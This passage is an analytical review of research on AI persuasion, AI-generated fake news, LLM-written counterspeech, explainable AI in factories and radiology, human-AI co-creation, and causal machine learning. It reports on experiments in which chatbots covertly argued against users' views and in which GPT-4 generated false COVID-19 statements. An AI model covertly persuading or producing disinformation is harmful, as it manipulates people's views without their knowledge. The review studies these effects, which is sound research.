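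In the trial, AI was more persuasive than humans in text chats with current models, so the meta-analysis's finding of parity no longer holds there. But when the researchers contacted participants again five to ten months later, AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 to a statistically undetectable 0.4.

Opinions are only part of what persuaders want. Ten of the meta-analysis's 12 results measured attitudes, one measured intentions and one measured behaviour. In Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026), *Artificial Intelligence Can Persuade People to Take Political Actions*, AI chats made people 12.8 points more likely to sign a real petition in one experiment and 19.7 points more likely in a second, where the best of eight strategies reached 23.7. But the versions of the AI that changed attitudes most were not the ones that won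 most signatures, and the two effects were essentially uncorrelated. A meta-analysis of attitudes may therefore say little about votes or donations. (AI did raise donations as well. In the trial with the canvassers, it increased giving to Save the Children by 21 pence of a £1 bonus, and the canvassers by 7.)

*Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) reports a field experiment that gave 3,160 people a chatbot for eight weeks. For one group, the chatbot covertly argued against their view of an economic policy whenever the topic came up. This shifted attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations, or about one percentage point. A single openly persuasive conversation at the end of the eight weeks shifted another group's attitudes by 0.36 standard deviations, or 21 percentage points.

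The authors conclude that survey experiments probably overstate the danger, because a chatbot can't force anyone into a long political argument. Their result doesn't show that hidden arguments fail to persuade people who read them, since someone who seldom mentioned the policy would seldom have seen one. But that limit applies outside experiments too, because a propagandist must first get people into a conversation, which the paid participants in the other trials had already agreed to.

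Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, argues that there is still no evidence of AI persuading people in the real world. He also uses the meta-analysis's account of format, topic and model to explain why the newest studies favour AI. This explanation relies too heavily on the meta-analysis's combined statistical model. Its coefficient for Claude, for instance, is negative, whereas Chen, Kalla and Le (2026), in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, found Claude models the most persuasive of those they tested on 19,145 people.

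### Sharing fake news without believing it

False stories can also spread through people who don't believe them. Bashardoust, Feuerriegel and Shrestha (2024), in *Comparing the willingness to share for human-generated vs. AI-generated fake news*, showed 988 Americans 20 false statements about COVID-19 in random order, ten written by humans and ten by GPT-4. Participants did not know that the statements were false or that AI had written any. They rated each statement's accuracy from 0 to 4 and said whether they would share it on social media.

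People believed the AI's statements less, rating 36.3% of them as accurate, compared with 49.6% of the human ones. Yet they were willing to share 11.94% of the AI's statements and 11.59% of the human ones, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Belief and sharing were only weakly correlated (0.162).

The comparison of belief gave the human statements an advantage. They came from fact-checking websites and an earlier study, so they had already attracted enough attention for someone to check or collect them. The AI statements were first drafts from the one-line prompt "Write an incorrect statement about COVID-19 and put it in quotation marks." A propagandist could generate hundreds of drafts and keep the best. With only ten statements on each side, a few unusually good or bad ones could also affect the averages.

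The result on sharing is more troubling for the same reason. People were as willing to share even unpolished AI statements as rumours that had already spread, and AI can produce far more of them. However, participants only said what they would share, and most of the 3,610 people recruited dropped out or failed the attention checks. Those who remained were probably more careful readers than the average social media user.

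Because every statement was false, the experiment couldn't test whether people would rather share the truth. A later study, *Beliefs and Sharing Intentions of Human- and AI-Generated Fake News* by Ádám Stefkovics and Dömötör Gere, used both real and fake headlines about the war in Ukraine in 27 European countries. People found the fake headlines less accurate than the real ones and were less willing to share them, whether a human or an AI had written them.

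### AI-written replies to hate speech

The 2023 comment expressed the hope that AI could write corrections at scale. Feuerriegel's group tested a related idea on X in the summer of 2024. *Generative AI may backfire for counterspeech* (Bär, Maarouf and Feuerriegel, 2024) reports the experiment, which tested replies asking people who had posted hateful content to reconsider. The researchers searched for hateful posts by keyword, checked them by hand and randomly assigned 2,664 of the users who wrote them to one of five groups.

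One group received no reply. Two received a generic message, written in advance by people, that either appealed to empathy or warned that such posts could damage the author's reputation. For the other two, Llama 3, an open model from Meta, tailored an empathetic reply or a warning to each post. All replies came from accounts that looked like those of ordinary users. The team then tracked the authors for two weeks.

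| Reply | Deleted the post | Hateful posts in the next two weeks | Change in toxicity |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 7.13% | 9.07 | +3.44% |
| Generic, empathy | 3.94% | 9.20 | +2.99% |
| Generic, warning | 7.72% | 8.04 | +1.88% |
| AI, empathy | 3.74% | 8.18 | +9.74% |
| AI, warning | 5.21% | 9.16 | +4.54% |

Only the generic warning clearly helped, reducing hateful posts by about one per person (p = 0.022). After controlling for differences between users, people who received the AI's empathetic reply were 2.89 points less likely to delete their post than people who received no reply (p = 0.035). The AI's warning led to 0.84 more hateful posts than the generic warning (p = 0.032), and the AI's empathetic reply led to more toxic language than the generic one (p = 0.048).

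The results support little more than the claim that the AI's replies "may backfire", and the evidence that they didn't help is stronger than the evidence that they did harm. The team made 12 comparisons with the control group and six between AI and generic replies. Four of the 18 were statistically significant, when chance alone would produce about one, and none would remain significant after a strict correction for multiple tests.

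The experiment also doesn't show what went wrong, because the AI's replies differed from the generic ones both in who wrote them and in being tailored to the post, and no group received a tailored reply from a human. Bär and colleagues suspect that people recognised the AI and felt deceived, but they did not measure this. The title of *Contextualized Counterspeech Can Be More Persuasive Than Generic Counterspeech* (2026) states a more hopeful result. The paper's models draw on users' earlier Reddit comments, and the paper warns that others could use the same technique for manipulation.

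The finding is a reason for caution about AI-written corrections, but it does not show that they fail, because these replies criticised a person's conduct in public, whereas a correction disputes a fact. The replies were also short and uninvited, unlike the long conversations in which AI persuades best. A platform that wants to use AI for corrections should probably offer a conversation to people who have questions, and test any automatic replies before sending them to millions of people.

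### Reporting which AI a study used

A practical problem in all these studies is that a model's name doesn't identify what the researchers tested. In the *Science* study, the August 2024 version of GPT-4o moved opinions by 8.6 points and the March 2025 version by 11.8. The meta-analysis had to put GPT-4 and GPT-4o mini in the same category. Bashardoust and colleagues used GPT-4 through Bing Chat, in a version from March 2023, and note that newer safety measures would block their prompt.

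A checklist published in June 2026 sets out what behavioural scientists should report when they use LLMs. Readers need at least the exact version, the date and the full prompt to judge whether two studies contradict each other or tested different things. But even a fully reported study can't be repeated with the same commercial model once its developer has withdrawn it. Bär and colleagues avoided this problem by using an open model and publishing their prompts, so other researchers can still generate replies in the same way and test them on another platform.

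## How people decide with AI, and why prediction is not enough

Feuerriegel's view of AI as a co-driver assumes that people can tell its good advice from its bad advice. Explainable AI, which shows users why a model gave its output, might help them do this. He has tested such explanations with factory workers and radiologists, and has also co-authored a paper that warns against them.

### Heatmaps in a factory and on X-rays

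The first experiment in *Explainable AI improves task performance in human–AI collaboration* (Senoner, Schallmoser and colleagues, 2024) took place at a Siemens factory in Switzerland. Forty-eight workers each checked 200 pictures of circuit boards, 28 of which had a defect such as a missing component. They had 35 minutes, or about ten seconds a picture. An AI gave each board a score from 0 to 100, and a score below 90 suggested a defect. Some workers, chosen at random, saw only the score. The others also saw a heatmap that highlighted where the board differed from a faultless one.

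The researchers measured balanced accuracy, the average of the share of faulty boards that a worker rejected and the share of good boards that the worker approved. It was 88.6% with the score alone and 96.3% with heatmaps, a gain of 7.7 percentage points (95% confidence interval 3.3 to 12.0). Workers with heatmaps caught 93.0% of the defects, compared with 82.0% for workers with only the score, and took no longer.

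In the second experiment, 113 radiologists in the United States looked for lung lesions on 50 chest X-rays, seven of which showed one. Here the heatmap marked the areas behind the AI's score. Balanced accuracy was 83.8% with heatmaps and 79.1% without, but both groups found 90.4% of the lesions, so the whole gain came from the healthy X-rays. These averages imply that radiologists correctly cleared about 77% of the healthy X-rays with heatmaps and 68% without, which could spare some patients a needless CT scan.

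The AI alone reached 95.6% on the circuit boards and 82.2% on the X-rays. People who saw only its score did worse than the AI in both experiments, so on average they would have done better by following it. People who also saw heatmaps did slightly better than the AI. This is good evidence for the co-driver view, provided that people get an explanation.

There is much less evidence on what people do when the AI is wrong. Factory workers with heatmaps overruled 96.9% of its errors, compared with 86.4% for those without. Radiologists with heatmaps overruled fewer errors than those without, 50.8% compared with 57.7%. The AI's accuracy figures imply that it misjudged five of the 200 boards and five of the 50 X-rays, so all four percentages are based on only ten pictures.

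A heatmap also shows a worker with ten seconds to spare which corner of the board to look at. That helps whether or not the worker understands the AI. An explanation of a credit score gives the reader no comparable place to look, so the gains may not carry over to such decisions.

### Explanations in words

An LLM can explain itself in sentences. Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026), in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, gave 101 American radiologists 20 cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, each with a short description and at least one CT or MRI scan. The radiologists typed in their own diagnoses. One group worked without AI, and the others received advice from GPT-4 in one of three formats:

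- The standard output named a diagnosis and gave little or no reasoning.
- The differential diagnosis listed the five most likely conditions, each with a short justification.
- The chain-of-thought explanation set out, step by step, how the model arrived at a single diagnosis.

| Format | GPT-4's own accuracy | Radiologists' gain over no AI | How often they adopted a wrong diagnosis |
|---|---|---|---|
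| Standard output | 75% | 5.0 points | 25.0–30.6% |
| Differential diagnosis | 65% | 2.5 points | 63.3–80.0% |
| Chain of thought | 80% | 12.2 points* | 30.4% |

The asterisk marks the only statistically significant gain. For the differential diagnosis, the accuracy and the last column refer to the first condition on the list. The ranges in the last column depend on whether GPT-4's explanation was correct.

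The list of five options worked poorly when GPT-4 was wrong. Spitzer and colleagues suspect that the list looks complete, so doctors stop looking for other options. They add that a list may suit future models that make fewer errors.

They also conclude that step-by-step reasoning helps doctors notice and correct the model's mistakes. Their figures support this when the reasoning is compared with the list. But radiologists adopted wrong diagnoses about as often with the reasoning as with the standard output, which gave almost no explanation.

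Part of the chain of thought's advantage came from better advice, because GPT-4 was right on 16 of the 20 cases when asked to reason step by step, compared with 15 and 13 in the other two formats. When the researchers kept only the cases where GPT-4 was equally right or wrong in every format, radiologists scored 94.0% with the chain of thought, 95.8% with the list and 89.6% with the standard output, and the chain of thought no longer had a significant effect. The researchers object that this drops the cases where help mattered most, and the chain of thought still comes out ahead in a regression that adjusts for GPT-4's correctness. Twenty cases are probably too few to separate the effect of better explanations from the effect of more accurate answers.

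GPT-4 alone also outperformed every group of radiologists, including those who received its advice. This somewhat weakens the case for the co-driver view, although doctors in a hospital have more information than a few lines of text and one or two scans.

### The warning about explanations

Martens, Shmueli and colleagues (2025), in *Beware of "Explanations" of AI*, argue that a poor explanation can do more harm than none. Feuerriegel is one of the paper's 17 authors. They note that many explanations come from a second algorithm, which describes the AI model after the fact. Such an explanation may cite a factor the model never used, or change when someone runs the method again. It may also be true but selective. For example, a bank could tell a woman that she would have got her loan if she had earned more, been in her job longer and asked for less, without telling her that she would also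 have got it if she were a man.

People already tend to defer to machines, and a convincing explanation can make them believe they understand a model when they don't. Martens and colleagues imagine a judge who reads that the main factors in a defendant's risk score are unstable employment, little community support and a criminal record. The judge throws out a plea agreement because of that list, although the model had predicted a low risk of reoffending. Conversely, a credit officer who gets 20 factors and a set of technical values may give up on a model that would have improved the bank's lending.

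The two experiments partly address this. Both measured whether people decided correctly, which is a better test than asking whether they trust the AI. The factory result is a counterexample to the worry about overtrust, because workers with heatmaps followed more of the AI's correct advice and less of its wrong advice. The radiologists with heatmaps followed more of both. Martens and colleagues would expect that result, as well as the deference to GPT-4's lists.

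Neither experiment addresses manipulation. Nobody at Siemens or in the radiology studies had a reason to mislead the participants, whereas a bank facing a discrimination claim has a reason to mislead. Spitzer and colleagues also acknowledge that an LLM's stated reasoning may not be what produced its answer.

The 2026 review *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare* found that explanations and statements of uncertainty had both good and bad effects elsewhere in medicine too. A hospital or factory should therefore test an explanation on its own staff, including plenty of cases in which the AI is wrong.

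### Who should lead

In these experiments, people responded to output the AI had already produced. Maier, Schneider and Feuerriegel (2025), in *Partnering with Generative AI*, varied who did the creative work. They asked 486 people in Britain to invent a new use for a car part such as a camera or a sensor. Four experts from a carmaker's innovation department rated the ideas for originality and usefulness.

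A control group worked alone. In the model-led group, people wrote an idea of up to ten words and GPT-4.1 rewrote it. In one human-led group, the model gave people suggestions, and in the other it gave them facts and analogies, followed by questions. A fifth group used an ordinary chatbot as they liked.

| Group | Quality | Diversity | Ownership (1–7) | Mental effort (0–100) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
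| No AI | 2.68 | 0.343 | 6.11 | 57 |
| Ordinary chatbot | 2.70 | 0.378 | 4.99 | 50 |
| Model-led | 3.11 | 0.309 | 5.03 | 41 |
| Human-led, suggestions | 2.78 | 0.333 | 5.24 | 58 |
| Human-led, questions | 2.96 | 0.379 | 5.71 | 60 |

Diversity measures how far an idea's text is from the average idea in its group. Ownership measures how strongly people felt the idea was theirs.

Only the model-led version and the questions improved quality significantly over no AI, and the difference between the two is small enough to be due to chance. The model-led ideas were more alike, and in a sample of conversations 90% of people accepted what the model had written. Questions kept the ideas varied and left people feeling that the work was mostly theirs, but required more effort.

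Maier and colleagues repeated the test with 640 people, who had to invent a product for students that would sell for less than £40. Questions and the model-led version again raised quality, by about half a standard deviation each. The researchers also tested a new model-led version with several rounds, and its ideas were about as diverse as those from the questions. Working in rounds may therefore matter as much for variety as having a human in the lead. However, people felt far less ownership of the ideas from the version with several rounds.

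Student raters were most willing to buy products from the questions (2.51) and from the model-led version with several rounds (2.50). They were less willing to buy products that the model had rewritten in one go (2.24) than products that people invented alone (2.34), even though raters had judged the rewritten products to be of higher quality.

The model-led ideas were just as good as the human-led ones, so the case for human leadership here rests on variety and commitment. A company that needs one decent idea quickly could let the model write it. The experiment provides little evidence about who should lead on a diagnosis or a takeover, where the AI can be plainly wrong and somebody has to notice.

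### Risk and effect

Feuerriegel remarked in 2022 that AI makes predictions but not decisions. The technical reason is that a prediction is not always enough to choose an action. An inspector who knows that a circuit board is faulty knows what to do with it, but a manager who knows that a customer is about to leave still doesn't know whether a discount would keep them. An explanation of the forecast won't help, because it shows which factors the model used, not what would change the customer's mind.

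Causal machine learning estimates what difference an action makes. Let Y(1) be the outcome if a person receives a treatment, which can be a discount as well as a drug, and Y(0) the outcome if they don't. The treatment effect for people with features x is

τ(x) = E[Y(1) − Y(0) | X = x]

Here E stands for the average, taken over everyone whose recorded features X equal x.

An invented example shows why this matters. Customer A will leave with probability 0.80, or 0.78 with a discount. Customer B will leave with probability 0.40, or 0.20 with a discount. The effect is 0.78 − 0.80 = −0.02 for A and 0.20 − 0.40 = −0.20 for B. A company that ranks customers by risk gives its discount to A, and one that ranks them by effect gives it to B. With 100 customers of each type, the first company would keep two who would otherwise have left and the second would keep 20. (If A's custom were worth more than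 ten times as much as B's, the discount should go to A after all. Somebody has to supply those values, and no forecast contains them.)

Treatment effects are hard to estimate because nobody observes both Y(1) and Y(0) for the same person. A simple method trains one model on people who got the treatment and another on people who didn't, uses both to predict a new person's outcome, and subtracts the second prediction from the first. Other methods search directly for groups that respond differently to the treatment. In a simplified illustration in *The High-benefit Approach*, a drug cuts adverse events by 3 percentage points among women over 65 and raises them by 2 points among men with lower blood pressure.

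Feuerriegel, Frauen and colleagues (2024), in *Causal machine learning for predicting treatment outcomes*, set out three standard assumptions that such methods need when the data come from ordinary records:

- One person's treatment does not affect another person's outcome, and the recorded outcome is the one that belongs to the treatment they received. Vaccines can break the first part, because they also protect people who don't get one.
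- People of every type had some chance of getting the treatment and some chance of not getting it. If doctors always operate on patients under 40, the records can't show how those patients do without surgery.
- The records contain everything that influenced both who got the treatment and how they fared.

The last assumption holds in a randomised trial because treatment is assigned by chance. It may not hold in hospital records, where doctors chose the treatment and may have had reasons that nobody wrote down.

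### Do reliable decisions need causal reasoning?

*Algorithms for reliable decision-making need causal reasoning* (Kern, Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues, 2025), a comment that Feuerriegel co-wrote, argues that developers can't escape these assumptions by ignoring them. A decision changes the outcome, so any system that recommends decisions relies on an assumption about what would have happened otherwise. A hospital might train a model on past patients to predict who will deteriorate. If doctors treated the sickest patients and saved many of them, the model will learn that such patients usually do well and underestimate the danger of leaving the next one untreated.

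More data does not fix this. Kern and colleagues separate two questions: whether the data could reveal the effect at all, even with unlimited records, and whether the available sample is large and clean enough to estimate it. More records help only with the second question. Systems also change the world they learned from, as when drivers choose new routes because of a traffic-light algorithm.

The title is stronger than the comment's argument. Its authors accept that prediction is enough when a decision does not change the thing predicted, such as rejecting a faulty circuit board. They call causal reasoning helpful but often unnecessary for low-stakes choices such as music recommendations. They also think it can do harm when its assumptions are guesses, as when a marketing team credits a promotion with sales that were due to the season.

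Their rule for high-stakes decisions is that causal assumptions nobody can verify should be a "red flag" against using a system. Nobody can fully verify that the records contain every relevant factor, so the rule, taken literally, would stop almost every medical system that learns treatment effects from records alone. The rule is more workable if it requires developers to show how wrong their assumptions could be before the recommendation changes.

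Feuerriegel's group has applied causal machine learning to cardiology. The papers that MCML lists include one on amiodarone, a drug that doctors use off-label for a newly irregular heartbeat, and one that predicts which patients with acute coronary syndrome benefit more from prasugrel and which from ticagrelor, two drugs against blood clots. The second paper reanalyses a randomised trial, which assigned the drugs by chance. Doctors normally choose which patients get a drug off-label, so their unrecorded reasons are more likely to bias an estimate of its effect.

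### When the records leave something out

Feuerriegel and colleagues warn that an unrecorded factor that influences both treatment and outcome can distort the estimated effect enough to reverse its sign, so that a helpful drug looks harmful.

In another invented example, a hospital has 100 severe and 100 mild cases, but its records don't show which is which. A drug lowers the death rate from 50% to 40% in severe cases and from 10% to 5% in mild ones. Doctors give it to 80 of the severe patients and 20 of the mild ones. Among the 100 treated patients, 32 + 1 = 33 die. Among the 100 untreated patients, 10 + 8 = 18 die. The drug seems to raise the death rate by 15 percentage points, but giving it to everyone instead of no one would lower the rate by 7.5 points.

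Causal sensitivity analysis deals with this by reporting a range instead of one number. The analyst assumes a limit on how strongly a hidden factor could have influenced the treatment, then calculates the lowest and highest effects that fit both the data and the limit. A common choice is to limit how much the hidden factor could have changed the odds of getting the drug. In the example, those odds were four to one for severe cases and one to four for mild ones, although they look even for everyone.

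If the analyst allows the hidden factor to shift the odds by up to fourfold, the drug could do anything from lowering the death rate by 24 points to raising it by 47. That range is wide, but it includes the true effect, which the original estimate of a 15-point increase missed. A hidden factor that shifts the odds about 1.8-fold is enough to account for the apparent harm.

Experts have to set the limit, for example by asking whether a hidden factor is likely to matter more than age does. Much of the research, including work by Feuerriegel's group, aims to make the bounds "sharp", meaning as narrow as the data and the limit allow. In recent papers, the group extends the idea to choosing a whole treatment policy when there may be hidden factors. It also uses instruments, which are variables that influence who gets a treatment and affect the outcome only through that treatment.

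Feuerriegel and colleagues concede that researchers have mostly tested causal methods on simulated or partly simulated data, because they can know the true effect only when they simulate it. Even sharp bounds can't make up for poor records. If the bounds on a treatment's effect include both benefit and harm, the data do not show whether to treat, and the surest way to find out is a randomised trial.
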